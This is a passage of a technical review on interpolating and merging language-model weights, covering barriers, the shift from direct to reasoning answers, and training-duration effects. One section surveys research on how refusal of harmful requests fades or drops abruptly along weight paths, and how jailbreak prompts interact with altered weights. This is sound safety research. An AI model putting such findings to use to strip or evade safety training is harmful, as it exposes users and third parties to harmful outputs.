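When Theus and colleagues allowed only reordering in the residual stream, the barrier between their language models fell to 1.58, compared with 0.41 when they allowed rotation. Scale alone doesn't explain the remaining barriers, since Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B are about the same size.

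A low barrier on WikiText overstates how well the merged language models work. Li and Shen trained the adjustments on WikiText and tested on a held-out part of it, so the search could tune the interpolated models to that kind of text, and it appears to have done so. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss per token, was about 13 for both Pythia-6.9B endpoints. One tenth of the way along the line, it was 16.2 before re-alignment and 9.7 afterwards, well below either endpoint.

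Other tasks benefited much less. For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia pair, the barrier on WikiText fell from 4.60 to 0.23. But on two sets of science questions, SciQ and ARC-Easy, a re-aligned merge scored 64% and 37%, against 84% and 57% for an original model. Merges without re-alignment scored 36% and 29%. Li and Shen report these gaps as a limitation and suggest that more training data for the adjustments might narrow them.

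Mixture-of-experts models have a further symmetry. They split a layer into several small networks, called experts, and a gate sets how much each expert contributes to the output for a given input. Reordering the experts doesn't change the model's output if the gate's weights are reordered to match. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, first match the experts of two models and then match the neurons within each pair of experts.

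With four experts there are only 24 orders, so the team could try them all. The method's choice was usually among the best five. In small vision transformers tested on CIFAR-10, matching lowered the barrier to about 4% to 11% of its original height, if the published ratios are read as percentages. These pairs were less independent than those in the table above, because Tran and colleagues put new, randomly initialised experts into a transformer and trained only those parts, so the rest of the two networks was identical. Their results show that matching works for the experts, but not whether it works for two mixture-of-experts models trained separately from the start.

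Interpolating between re-aligned networks can also improve on the endpoints' accuracy for part of the line. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) trained 100 ResNet-20 classifiers at each of several widths, paired them and reordered their units to match. Accuracy was highest near the ends of the line and lower in the middle, although the effect's full name is "Brief Unexpected Mid-Interpolation Peak". In networks 16 times the usual width, moving a tenth of the way towards the other network raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by an average of 0.18 percentage points. Without re-alignment, the same move lowered it by 0.07 points. Moving the same distance in a random direction gave no gain, so the benefit depends on moving towards another trained network.

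The gain nearly vanished at the standard width and at twice that width, where reordering still left large barriers. A good score near one end of the line therefore doesn't show that models in the middle perform well. This also applies to lines between base and aligned models, such as the one for Qwen2.5-3B, where the best merge was close to the aligned end.

### Why an aligned model's units usually stay in place

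Reordering explains barriers between separately trained networks because units at the same position in the two networks can have different roles. An aligned model starts with the base model's weights, so each unit starts with the same role it has in the base model. Song and Zheng argue that fine-tuning preserves this correspondence.

Wang's measurements give a rough limit on how many units could have traded places during training. If two units with unrelated weights trade places, the cosine similarity between the old and new weights at their positions falls from 1 to about 0. If the units that traded places held a share p of the weights' squared length, the overall similarity could be at most about 1 − p. For the Qwen2.5-7B pair, the similarity is above 0.999, so p can be at most about 0.1% and almost no units can have traded places.

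Other symmetries don't need a sudden swap. Consider again the network that multiplies its input by a and then by b. It works perfectly whenever ab = 1, so training could move it from a = b = 1 to a = s, b = 1/s through a series of perfect networks. The average of the starting and final weights multiplies the input by

(1 + s)(1 + 1/s)/4 = (2 + s + 1/s)/4.

This is 1.002 for s = 1.1, which is harmless, but 1.56 for s = 4. A network can therefore leave the region where straight lines to its starting point are safe, even if its loss never rises during training, because the low-loss valley curves and the straight line passes outside it.

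Rotations of the residual stream behave similarly. Suppose one model is a copy of the other with its residual stream rotated by an angle φ. When their weights are averaged, each layer writes its output partly in the original direction and partly in the rotated one, and later layers read from the same mix of directions. Ignoring normalisation, a fraction (1 + cos φ)/2 of the signal gets through, which is 99% for a rotation of 10 degrees, 50% for 90 degrees and zero for 180 degrees.

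When Theus and colleagues matched their separately trained vision transformers, the rotation angles they needed were spread almost evenly around the full circle. A fine-tuned model would have to rotate far from its base before this effect became serious. Very small rotations could still matter in a deep network if the losses at successive layers add up.

A descendant can also leave its base model's basin by learning to compute a different function. Re-alignment can't undo this, since it only changes how a network expresses the function it already has. Song and Zheng cite supporting evidence from Lubana and colleagues, who found that networks relying on very different features don't have simple low-loss paths between them. Large optimiser steps may also carry a model over a ridge into another basin.

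Neyshabur and colleagues report an indirect sign of such a move. They tested how sensitive each part of a network was to changes in its weights and found a transition point in networks trained from scratch, which they suggest may come from a change of basin during training. They also found that higher layers tolerate less change than lower ones, which fits the gains Lin and colleagues got from averaging only the lowest layers.

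### Ancestry, closeness and a barrier-free line

Two models may share an ancestor, have similar weights, and have no barrier on the line between them. These three properties often occur together, but none guarantees another. Discussions of merging often treat them as one. Song and Zheng, for example, say that shared initialisation matters because it keeps ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ small, which lowers the upper bound on the barrier.

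Models with a common ancestor can still have a barrier on the line between their weights. The clearest examples are the image classifiers that started from identical random weights. Among language models, Qwen2.5 and its descendant Qwen2.5-Coder are another example.

Two networks can be close together and still have a barrier between them. On the chest X-rays, Neyshabur and colleagues measured a distance of about 200 between two fine-tuned networks, with no barrier, and about 255 between two networks trained from scratch, with a barrier. With the same curvature limit κ, that difference in distance raises the largest possible barrier by only about 63%, so the direction of the line between the networks and the loss landscape along it must account for much of the contrast. On the photographs, the distances were 193 for the fine-tuned pair and 815 for the pair trained from scratch, so those results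 alone could have suggested that distance explained the whole contrast.

The X-ray distances also show that fine-tuned networks aren't always closer to the pretrained network than to each other. Each fine-tuned network was about 237 from the pretrained one, farther than the two were from each other. The order was reversed for the other three image collections.

Conversely, the line between two networks can be barrier-free even if they share no training or their weights are far apart. The re-aligned vision transformers in the table shared no training, and their barrier fell to zero. Distance alone doesn't create a barrier either, because if a hidden unit has an output weight of zero in both networks, its incoming weights can differ by any amount without changing the output of any model on the line.

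An aligned model's descent from its base model is therefore a good reason to expect a usable linear path between their weights, but the path still has to be tested. If it has a barrier, re-alignment would be worth trying, although none of the four re-alignment studies reports a test on a model and its own descendant. In all of their pairs, the two networks had separately learned the parts to be matched.

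If gradient-based matching lowered the barrier on a base-to-aligned line, the cause might be a symmetry that had drifted during post-training, or tuning of the interpolated models to the text used for matching, as with Pythia on WikiText. Matching by weights alone avoids the second possibility because it uses no text. But on the separately trained 1-billion-parameter Pythia pair, the barrier rose slightly after weight matching, from 4.60 to 4.75, so a failure of weight matching on a base-to-aligned line would not rule out a symmetry as the cause. A more informative comparison would apply the same gradient-based matching to a descendant with a barrier and to one without, and check both on tasks unrelated to the matching text.

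## Abrupt changes of behaviour along the path

Two good models can have nearly identical weights and still behave very differently from the models interpolated between them. The clearest measurements come from two assistants that Alibaba released in 2025. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 answers directly, while Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 writes out a long chain of reasoning first. Both are post-trained, so the line between them isn't a base-to-aligned path, but it does show how abruptly behaviour can change between models with similar weights.

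### The line between a direct model and a reasoning model

In *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning* (2025, presented at ACL 2026), Wu, Yang and colleagues tested models along this line, with the Instruct model at λ = 0 and the Thinking model at λ = 1. They sampled 64 answers to each problem in AIME'25, a mathematics competition, and eight to each question in IFEval and in GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. They counted an answer as explicit thinking if it contained the marker that closes the Thinking model's reasoning.

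| λ | IFEval | AIME'25 | GPQA-Diamond | AIME answers with explicit thinking | Tokens per IFEval answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.5 | 46.6 | 41.3 | 0.0% | 1,174 |
| 0.2 | 79.7 | 52.2 | 48.9 | 0.0% | 4,933 |
| 0.4 | 70.2 | 55.8 | 61.3 | 1.4% | 6,492 |
| 0.5 | 68.8 | 62.5 | 64.5 | 59.6% | 2,932 |
| 0.6 | 85.9 | 71.0 | 66.2 | 100.0% | 1,445 |
| 0.8 | 86.9 | 80.5 | 66.2 | 99.9% | 1,556 |
| 1 | 86.6 | 80.4 | 65.8 | 99.9% | 2,091 |

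The endpoints differ by only 3 points on IFEval, but the model halfway between them scores almost 15 points below the worse endpoint. Moving λ from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the score by 17 points. AIME accuracy stays within about 7 points of a straight line between the endpoints' scores and never falls below the Instruct model's.

The model at λ = 0.4 still works, since it scores 10 points above the chord on GPQA-Diamond. IFEval scores collapse in the middle of the path because the model's way of answering has become unsuitable for that kind of test.

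Neither the sampling settings nor the use of a straight path explains the dip. At λ = 0.4, Wu and colleagues tried twelve combinations of sampling settings, and the IFEval score stayed between 69.7 and 71.3. Spherical interpolation gave 68.7, almost the same as the linear midpoint. For the Qwen3-4B pair, an equal average gives the lowest IFEval score in the table. Equal averaging is a natural default, and Moonshot AI used it to combine a long-reasoning and a short-reasoning model for Kimi k1.5.

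### Three stages

Wu and colleagues divide the line into three stages. In the first, up to about λ = 0.4, the model almost never produces the closing marker, but its answers to IFEval and GPQA-Diamond get much longer. On AIME, the share of problems it solves at least once in 64 attempts rises from 76.7% to 90.0%, while its average accuracy per attempt rises by only 9 points.

As the interpolation coefficient rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the share of answers with explicit thinking goes from almost none to all. Average accuracy per attempt on AIME rises by another 15 points, but the share of problems solved at least once doesn't change, so the model has become more consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve.

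Beyond λ = 0.6, the main change is that answers get longer, growing on AIME from about 12,700 tokens to 22,800. At λ = 0.8, the model uses 17,600 tokens and already matches the Thinking model's accuracy.

Wu and colleagues attribute the fall on IFEval to longer answers, since some of its prompts limit the length. This is probably only part of the explanation. In one example they print, the answer must be one of three short phrases. The model at λ = 0.4 writes a paragraph of reasoning much like the Thinking model's, but ends it with a marker meant for tool calls instead of the one that closes reasoning. If the scoring program recognises reasoning only by its closing marker, it would count the whole paragraph as part of the answer, and the response would fail a word limit meant only for the final phrase.

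The scores at λ = 0.5 are compatible with this. The interpolated model succeeds in at least one of eight attempts on 93.0% of IFEval prompts, compared with 89.5% for the Instruct model, so it can usually follow the instructions. About 70% of its IFEval answers contain the closing marker. If those answers score 86%, as answers with the marker do at λ = 0.6, the answers without it can score only about 29%.

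Counting only answers with explicit thinking therefore seems to miss some reasoning. At λ = 0.4, only 4% of GPQA-Diamond answers contain the end-of-thinking marker, but the average answer is ten times as long as the Instruct model's and accuracy is 20 points higher. Reasoning appears to develop gradually, before the model reliably marks where it ends.

The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B pair changes later, with the second stage running from about λ = 0.5 to 0.8. On AIME, the rate of explicit thinking is 1.5% at λ = 0.55, 48% at 0.6 and 100% at 0.8. The IFEval dip is also much shallower. The lowest measured score, 78.8 at λ = 0.6, is less than 5 points below the Instruct model's 83.4. Wu and colleagues also report the three stages between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on Llama, with the change between 0.4 and 0.8. So the pattern occurs in more than one pair, but the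 λ at which it occurs varies between pairs.

### How a smooth change can look like a switch

Wu and colleagues call the second stage a "phase transition", but nothing inside the network has to jump. A language model assigns a score to every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. If the difference between two tokens' scores changes steadily with λ, the probability of one of them stays near zero, rises quickly and then stays near one. The log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), recover the steady change. Applied to the share of IFEval answers with explicit thinking, they give:

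| λ | Share with explicit thinking | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.6% | −4.1 |
| 0.5 | 69.9% | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 99.6% | 5.5 |

The log-odds rise by 5.0 in one step and 4.7 in the next, which is nearly linear. Three points are too few to establish the shape, and each share is an average over many different prompts, but a steady shift in the model's preferences would be enough to explain the figures.

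*Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about training. It tracked individual words during the fine-tuning of a small model, SmolLM-360M, and attributes both sudden and gradual changes in the output to smooth crossings in the conversion from scores to probabilities. The measurements were taken across training steps, so they support the mechanism but don't show what happens along any particular line between two models.

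The loss can also change smoothly while behaviour changes abruptly. *Thinking at the Right Size* (2026) interpolated between small models distilled from base and post-trained models and found smooth changes in loss on text with and without explicit reasoning. The closing marker is one token in an answer thousands of tokens long, so it has a tiny effect on the average loss even when it determines how a program parses the whole answer.

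The effect also depends on several parts of the network changing together. Wu and colleagues applied λ = 0.8 to only some of the 36 layers and left the others at their Instruct values:

| Layers interpolated | AIME'25 | Explicit thinking |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 42.5 | 0.0% |
| Middle third | 54.7 | 10.6% |
| Last third | 51.4 | 31.2% |
| Middle and last thirds | 69.5 | 100.0% |
| All | 80.5 | 99.9% |

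Changing the middle and last thirds of the layers together produces far more explicit thinking than the sum of their separate effects. Changing only the first third lowers accuracy below that of both endpoints. Leaving the feed-forward layers at their Instruct values reduces explicit thinking to 0.7%, while leaving the attention layers at theirs doesn't affect explicit thinking but lowers accuracy by 9 points.

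### Why distance doesn't predict the shape

Wu and colleagues also measured how much the weights of the Qwen3-4B models differ, using a score that is smaller for more similar models. The Instruct and Thinking models are the closest pair, at 0.0269. The pretrained base and the Instruct model are about twice as far apart, at 0.0562. The deep dip on IFEval therefore lies between the two most similar models in the family, so a small distance doesn't guarantee a smooth curve. Wu and colleagues didn't publish the curve between the base and Instruct models, so we can't tell from their data whether that longer path is smoother.

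They blended the Thinking model with three partners, always at λ = 0.8. One was the original Qwen3-4B, a hybrid model that can answer with or without explicit thinking.

| Partner | Distance from Thinking model | AIME'25 | IFEval | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 0.0269 | 80.5 | 87.0 | 66.2 |
| Hybrid | 0.0633 | 81.9 | 88.0 | 66.2 |
| Pretrained base | 0.0638 | 67.7 | 85.0 | 62.3 |

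The hybrid and the base are almost equally far from the Thinking model, but blending the Thinking model with the hybrid scores 14 points higher on AIME than blending it with the base. The hybrid blend also slightly outperforms the Instruct blend on both AIME and IFEval, even though the Instruct model is much closer to the Thinking model.

A rough calculation supports the same conclusion about the dip. If the distance score shrinks in proportion along a line, the blend with the base and the midpoint between the Instruct and Thinking models are both about 0.013 from the Thinking model. Yet the blend with the base scores 85.0 on IFEval and the midpoint scores 68.8, so the direction of the move must matter.

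The blend with the base also gives direct evidence about a base-to-aligned line, though only at one point. A fifth of the way from the Thinking model back to the base, the rate of explicit thinking is still at or near 100% on all three tests, but the quality of the reasoning has already dropped, with AIME accuracy down 13 points.

Moving off the line can do more damage. Task arithmetic combines two models by adding their task vectors to a reference model, each multiplied by a factor α. With m for the midpoint of the Instruct and Thinking weights, the result is

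θ_merged = m + (2α − 1)·(m − θ_reference).

The reference cancels out only when α is 0.5. Any larger value pushes the result past the midpoint, away from the reference. Using settings from earlier work, Wu and colleagues found that task arithmetic scored 76.3 on IFEval with the pretrained base as reference but only 39.0 with the hybrid Qwen3-4B. The merge with the hybrid reference also wrote very long answers, averaging 8,116 tokens on IFEval, and only 7.6% of them contained explicit thinking.

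The hybrid may be a poor reference because it isn't clearly an ancestor of the other two. Wu and colleagues suggest that the newer models may descend from it, but the Instruct model is slightly closer to the pretrained base than to the hybrid. The drop also doesn't appear in the 30B family, where the hybrid reference scored 78.9 on IFEval and the pretrained base scored 76.1.

### Choosing λ for each question

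*System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2026) uses the same Qwen3-4B pair but describes the path as smooth. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests rises fairly smoothly, from 78.4% for the Instruct model to 81.0%, 85.3% and 89.9% at λ = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Over the same three values, however, explicit thinking goes from 0% to 64% to 100%.

Yang and colleagues argue that the models satisfy linear mode connectivity because the cosine similarity of their weights exceeds 0.99 in every layer, but similar weights alone don't establish connectivity. Their main tests of this pair also cover only mathematics, where Wu and colleagues found no dip either.

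Their other text pair gives evidence on interpolation between a model and its fine-tuned version. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on reasoning written by a larger model. GSM8K, which appears in the next table, is a set of school-level word problems.

| λ | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K explicit thinking | AIME'25 accuracy | AIME'25 explicit thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
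| 0 | 55.3% | 0% | 3.3% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 85.5% | 0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 91.9% | 71% | 20.0% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 91.2% | 99% | 30.0% | 60% |
| 1 | 89.6% | 100% | 30.0% | 100% |

Accuracy never falls below both endpoints, and on GSM8K it peaks between them. Most of the gain on GSM8K comes before any answer contains the marker. The format then switches within a narrow range of λ, later on harder problems. A single λ can therefore give mostly one behaviour on easy prompts and mostly the other on hard ones.

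This order is the wrong way round for saving computation, because a fixed λ near the switch produces more explicit thinking on easy problems than on hard ones. Yang and colleagues instead set λ separately for each question. One of their methods asks both endpoint models for a short answer and measures their confidence, C_I for the Instruct model and C_T for the Thinking model. It then computes

S = 1 − (C_I + C_T)/2 + |C_I − C_T|, λ = 1/(1 + e^(−(S − 0.3)/0.3)).

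λ rises when the models have low confidence or disagree. If both are 90% confident, λ is about 0.34, where explicit thinking is rare. If one is 90% confident and the other 50%, λ is about 0.79, where nearly every answer includes it. Although λ is continuous, in practice the formula often puts the merged model on one side or the other of the abrupt change in behaviour.

For the Qwen3-4B pair, this method reached 90.7% average accuracy with 40% fewer tokens than the Thinking model, which scored 88.2%. A fixed λ of 0.7 reached 89.9% but used only 27% fewer tokens. A second method, which trains a small model to predict the best λ for each question, reached 91.6% with 29% fewer tokens.

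### Does refusal fade or switch?

There is little evidence on how safety behaviour changes along the line between base and aligned weights. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) interpolated between the pretrained Llama-2-7B and its chat version in 20 steps. They gave each model 80 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no refusal keyword. Near the chat model, they found a flat region where the interpolated models were as safe as the chat model, so refusal there doesn't fade in proportion to λ.

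The base model's end of the curve is harder to interpret. Base and chat models use different prompt formats, so Peng and colleagues tested models along the whole line both with and without the chat format. With the chat format, the base model often repeated the instructions that developers place before the user's message. The keyword detector counted some of this repetition as refusal, which made the base model look safer than it was.

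Peng and colleagues also report a much sharper change, a "step-like drop" in safety, when aligned models are moved in random directions. In four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, refusal stayed constant for some distance and then disappeared almost at once, while the text remained fluent. They used deterministic sampling, so each request gets either a refusal or an answer at any given distance. For the average over 80 requests to drop so steeply, most of the refusals must disappear at about the same distance. Refusal could disappear more gradually along the line towards the base model, because that line isn't a random direction.

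Hu and colleagues' ToxiGen scores drop sharply between λ = 1 and λ = 0.9, which fits poorly with a flat region near the aligned model. But prompt format may explain part of that drop, and the two results come from different models and tests, so they don't establish how wide the safe region usually is.

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) ran more detailed experiments on small transformers trained on an invented language, in which some combinations of task and subject were unsafe. Safety training taught the models to answer those combinations with a null token. The resulting weight change altered how the models processed unsafe inputs but barely affected safe ones, which suggests that a developer could scale the safety update without losing much of the model's other behaviour.

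Jain and colleagues then scaled the update from 0 to 1.5 times its trained size. For supervised safety training, scaling beyond 1 made the models more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training), with little loss of performance on safe inputs. It did not have this benefit for preference training or unlearning. The starting point was an instruction-tuned model, so these interpolation paths cover only the safety stage.

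Jain and colleagues measured internal activations, but not refusals, on the line from Llama-2-7B to its chat version. The separation between activations for safe and unsafe requests grew as λ increased. Refusals could still increase suddenly, because a gradual internal change can produce a sudden change in output. Yang and colleagues found this combination in the Qwen3-4B pair, where the main direction of variation in the hidden states had a correlation of 0.97 with λ while explicit thinking went from 0% to 100%.

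Swapping whole parts of a network also suggests that refusal won't change in proportion to the share of aligned weights. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) copied weights from aligned models into their unaligned counterparts for two pairs of models. Copying the feed-forward layers restored at least 2.7 times as much refusal of malicious prompts as copying the attention layers. Adding more aligned blocks sometimes reduced refusal, and a selected subset could do better than all the feed-forward layers. The blocks' contributions therefore don't simply add up, though these hybrids aren't on the straight line between the models, where every block changes at the same rate.

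Reward is likely to change more gradually than refusal of a particular request, because reward is usually averaged over many prompts. This average can change smoothly even if each answer switches abruptly, provided the answers switch at different values of λ. Lin and colleagues obtained intermediate rewards by averaging the model weights from before and after RLHF.

Testing an interpolated model with existing jailbreaks can make it look safer than it is. Peng and colleagues tested prompts that other researchers had optimised against Llama-2-7B-chat and found that small random changes to the weights could make many of them fail. Those prompts were optimised for the original weights, and an attacker could optimise new ones for the altered model. A fair test of an interpolated model therefore needs attacks optimised against that model.

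## Training duration and learning rate

The number and size of post-training steps affect how far the weights move from the base model and in what direction, so either could determine whether models interpolated between the base and aligned weights still work well. However, most experiments that vary them merge several models (experts) fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, so their results apply only partly to a base model and its aligned version.

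A merge of several experts has the weights θ_base + c₁τ₁ + c₂τ₂ + …, where each expert has its own task vector τ and coefficient c. With a single expert, this is the base-to-aligned line. With two experts and constant curvature, the curvature adds

½·[c₁²·τ₁ᵀHτ₁ + c₂²·τ₂ᵀHτ₂ + 2c₁c₂·τ₁ᵀHτ₂]

to the loss. Each of the first two terms depends on one task vector, and longer training or larger steps could increase it on a base-to-aligned line as well. The third term comes from the interaction of the two task vectors and has no counterpart on a line with only one. The merged model's accuracy reflects all three terms at once. If a merge gets worse when its experts train for longer, that is therefore only indirect evidence about the base-to-aligned line.

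### Training the experts for longer

In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned experts for 2 to 2,048 steps, doubling the number each time. Eight experts started from CLIP ViT-B-32, a pretrained image model, and each learned to classify a different set of images. Seven started from T5-Base, a language model with 220 million parameters, and learned tasks such as question answering and recognising paraphrases. They trained one set of experts with full fine-tuning and another with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Each merge combined experts trained for the same number of steps.

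The next table compares three merging methods. Averaging gives every expert equal weight. Task arithmetic scales all the task vectors by one adjustable coefficient. TIES discards the smallest changes in each task vector, chooses a sign for each parameter by weighted majority, and averages only the changes with that sign.

| Experts | Method | Best merge | Merge at 2,048 steps | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
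| CLIP, full fine-tuning | Averaging | 65.9% (2,048 steps) | 65.9% | 0.0 |
| CLIP, full fine-tuning | Task arithmetic | 72.7% (256 steps) | 69.8% | 2.9 |
| CLIP, full fine-tuning | TIES | 75.8% (256 steps) | 73.8% | 2.0 |
| CLIP, LoRA | Averaging | 65.4% (128 steps) | 60.3% | 5.1 |
| CLIP, LoRA | Task arithmetic | 67.0% (128 steps) | 61.1% | 5.9 |
| CLIP, LoRA | TIES | 66.9% (128 steps) | 50.7% | 16.2 |
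| T5, full fine-tuning | Averaging | 65.2% (1,024 steps) | 65.0% | 0.2 |
| T5, full fine-tuning | Task arithmetic | 73.7% (256 steps) | 70.1% | 3.6 |
| T5, full fine-tuning | TIES | 75.7% (256 steps) | 72.2% | 3.5 |

The fully fine-tuned experts kept improving while most of their merges got worse. Between 256 and 2,048 steps, average expert accuracy rose from 88.4% to 90.0% on images and from 78.2% to 81.9% on language. Task arithmetic also peaked early with a 3-billion-parameter T5 model. With a larger image model, ViT-L-14, it lost only 1.6 points after its peak.

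LoRA merges lost more performance than merges of fully fine-tuned models, but the learning rate for LoRA was ten times as high on images and five times as high on language, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the adapters. Horoi and colleagues also varied the rank of the image adapters and found that higher ranks reduced the drop. The rank limits how many independent directions each weight matrix can change in.

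Longer training hardly hurt plain averaging of fully fine-tuned models, probably because averaging eight experts multiplies each task vector by only 1/8. If 1/8 is below the best coefficient, longer task vectors partly make up for it. Averaging still scored lower than task arithmetic and TIES at 2,048 steps.

The drop in task arithmetic is more informative because the team chose a new coefficient for each training duration. If longer training only lengthened all the task vectors by the same factor, a smaller coefficient would give the same merged model. The lower accuracy therefore means that the task vectors changed direction or that some grew more than others, which a single shared coefficient can't correct.

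Merging coefficients alone can make a large difference. *CABS+* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) merged two fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using a method that differs from its predecessor mainly in how it searches for each task vector's coefficient. The average over six benchmarks rose from 42.7 to 45.1, and IFEval from 45 to 56. Liu and colleagues also list training configuration among six factors that affect how well models merge.

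### Does memorisation explain the drop?

Horoi and colleagues attribute the drop to models memorising difficult training examples. They scored each image's difficulty by how far a model's predicted probabilities were from the correct label after 32 steps, averaged over ten runs. After the first 100 steps, the hardest 10% of images accounted for over half of the total loss, so later training mostly fitted them.

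To measure memorisation directly, the team trained 40 models on each image dataset, leaving out a random selection of easy, medium and hard images each time. The memorisation score is the difference in confidence on an image between models trained with it and models trained without it. For hard images, it rose from 0.21 at 256 steps to 0.45 at 2,048. For medium images it stayed around 0.05, and for easy ones it never exceeded 0.01.

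Merging then undid much of this late learning. More than half of the images that an expert classified correctly but the merged model misclassified were among the hardest 30%. The proposed explanation is that memorising unusual examples requires changes specific to one expert, which interfere with the changes in the others.

The evidence that models memorise late in training is strong, but the evidence that this makes merging worse is weaker. A model usually classifies hard examples by a narrow margin, so almost any damage to its weights would affect them first. The share of weights with a sign conflict also rose only from 7.8% at 256 steps to 8.0% at 2,048. When Horoi and colleagues removed the hardest 1% to 10% of images from training, the merges got worse, and they conclude that a merged model needs some memorisation to generalise well.

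Another of their experiments suggests that interference between averaged weights isn't the whole explanation. The team put LoRA experts into a mixture-of-experts model, which keeps each expert's weights separate, and trained the combined model for another 4,000 steps. It reached 87.3% with experts that had trained for 256 steps and 85.1% with experts that had trained for 2,048. Long training had made the experts a worse starting point even though their weights were never averaged. If this is also true of post-training, a long run could make an aligned model harder to adapt further, even if the linear path between it and the base model has no barrier.

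### Training past the lowest validation loss

Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, reach a different conclusion about methods like TIES. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual data and safety. The experts were rank-16 LoRA adapters on a copy of the model compressed to 4 bits per weight, and the learning rate stayed constant after a short warm-up.

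They defined T* as the training step with the lowest held-out loss, separately for each domain and model size. They then merged the five experts at eight points between 0.25 and 5 times T*. Two of their methods don't appear in the table above. DARE+TIES drops weight changes at random and enlarges the remaining ones before applying TIES. Greedy soup adds one expert at a time and keeps it only if the merged model improves on held-out data.

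The next table gives the range of best durations for the four domains other than safety, in multiples of T*. The scores average the best result in each domain. Those results can come from merges at different durations, so the averages are upper limits that a single merge may not reach.

| Method | Best duration, 0.8B | Best duration, 2B | Best duration, 4B | Score, 0.8B | Score, 2B | Score, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
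| Averaging | 0.25–1 | 0.25–0.5 | 0.25–0.75 | 23.6 | 40.5 | 54.7 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.25–3 | 0.25–3 | 0.25–2 | 30.9 | 43.7 | 62.3 |
| Greedy soup | 0.25–0.75 | 0.25–2 | 0.25–3 | 27.3 | 44.1 | 61.1 |
| TIES | 1.5–3 | 2–3 | 3–5 | 31.1 | 39.5 | 59.8 |
| DARE+TIES | 2–5 | 0.25–5 | 3–5 | 29.1 | 37.0 | 55.1 |

Averaging works best with experts that stopped training early, while TIES works best with experts trained well past T*. Suppose the maths expert changes a weight by 0.10 while the other four change it by 0.01, −0.01, −0.02 and 0.01. Averaging gives 0.018, less than a fifth of the maths expert's change. If TIES discards the four small changes, it keeps the full 0.10. Kozodoi and colleagues hypothesise that training past T* adds mostly small or conflicting changes, which averaging keeps and TIES removes. They also suggest that larger models spread these changes over more weights, making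 each one smaller and easier to discard, which would explain why the best training duration for TIES increases with model size.

The reported scores only partly support the recommendation to train experts for 2 to 5 times T* and merge them with TIES or DARE+TIES. TIES scores best only at 0.8 billion parameters, and by just 0.2 points. At 2 billion, even averaging scores higher. Scores also don't rise steadily with training. In mathematics at 4 billion parameters, TIES scores 60.3% at a quarter of T*, 54.9% at T* and 66.7% at three times T*, compared with 61.6% for the model before any fine-tuning.

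Averaging does surprisingly badly in these experiments. At 0.8 billion parameters, averaging the experts at T* scores below both the original model and the relevant expert in mathematics, code and instruction following. The way the adapters were combined might contribute. LoRA stores a weight change as a product BA of two small matrices, and the paper doesn't specify whether averaging was applied to the products or to the factors. Averaging two experts' factors separately gives

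½(B₁ + B₂)·½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁),

and the last two products belong to neither expert. Horoi and colleagues average the products and advise against merging the factors for this reason.

How often a merged model refuses harmful requests also depends on the merging method. At 4 billion parameters, the averaged model's refusal rate falls from 25.5% at T* to 6% at five times T*, while the TIES model's rate rises from 53.5% at T* to 68.5% at three times T*. At 2 billion parameters, the TIES model's rate falls from 36% at T* to 16.5% at three times T*. Longer training therefore doesn't reliably preserve refusal, even with TIES, which removes conflicting changes.

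The loss barrier between pairs of experts rises with training duration but stays below 0.35 at five times T*. Kozodoi and colleagues call this moderate and conclude that LoRA probably keeps the experts within the pretrained basin. If the loss is in nats per token, a rise of 0.35 increases perplexity by about 42%, which could matter a lot for long answers. Because the barrier is between two experts, it doesn't establish whether there is a barrier on the linear path from either expert to the original model.

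The disagreement with Horoi and colleagues over TIES remains unexplained. In their LoRA experiments, TIES dropped the most of any method. Kozodoi and colleagues point to their higher LoRA rank and larger models, and say that their constant learning rate may have amplified the effects of overtraining. The two papers also use different starting points for overtraining. Horoi and colleagues compare step counts over which the fully fine-tuned experts' accuracy was still rising, while Kozodoi and colleagues count from the lowest validation loss. An expert in the first study can therefore be past the best duration for merging without having reached the equivalent of the second study's T*.

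### Learning rate and the noise in training

The effect of the learning rate isn't simply that larger steps do more damage. Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2025), in *How Does the Optimizer Implicitly Bias the Model Merging Loss Landscape?*, relate it to the randomness of training. Each step uses a small batch of data, so its gradient differs from the gradient over the full dataset. They define the effective noise scale as

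noise ∝ η/(B(1 − μ))·tr Σ.

Here η is the learning rate, B the batch size, and μ the momentum, the fraction of the previous update that carries over into the next. The last factor, tr Σ, is the total variance of the gradient across examples, which depends on the data. Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size leaves the noise unchanged, while raising momentum from 0 to 0.9 multiplies the noise by ten.

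In the main experiments, the researchers trained an image classifier at a constant learning rate, copied it, and finished training both copies with a falling rate. They then averaged the copies' weights and measured the gain in accuracy over a single copy. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a higher learning rate reduced the gain for batches of 16 images but increased it for batches of 128 or 256. When they plotted the gain against effective noise, the curves for different batch sizes lined up, and the gain rose to a peak and then fell as the noise increased.

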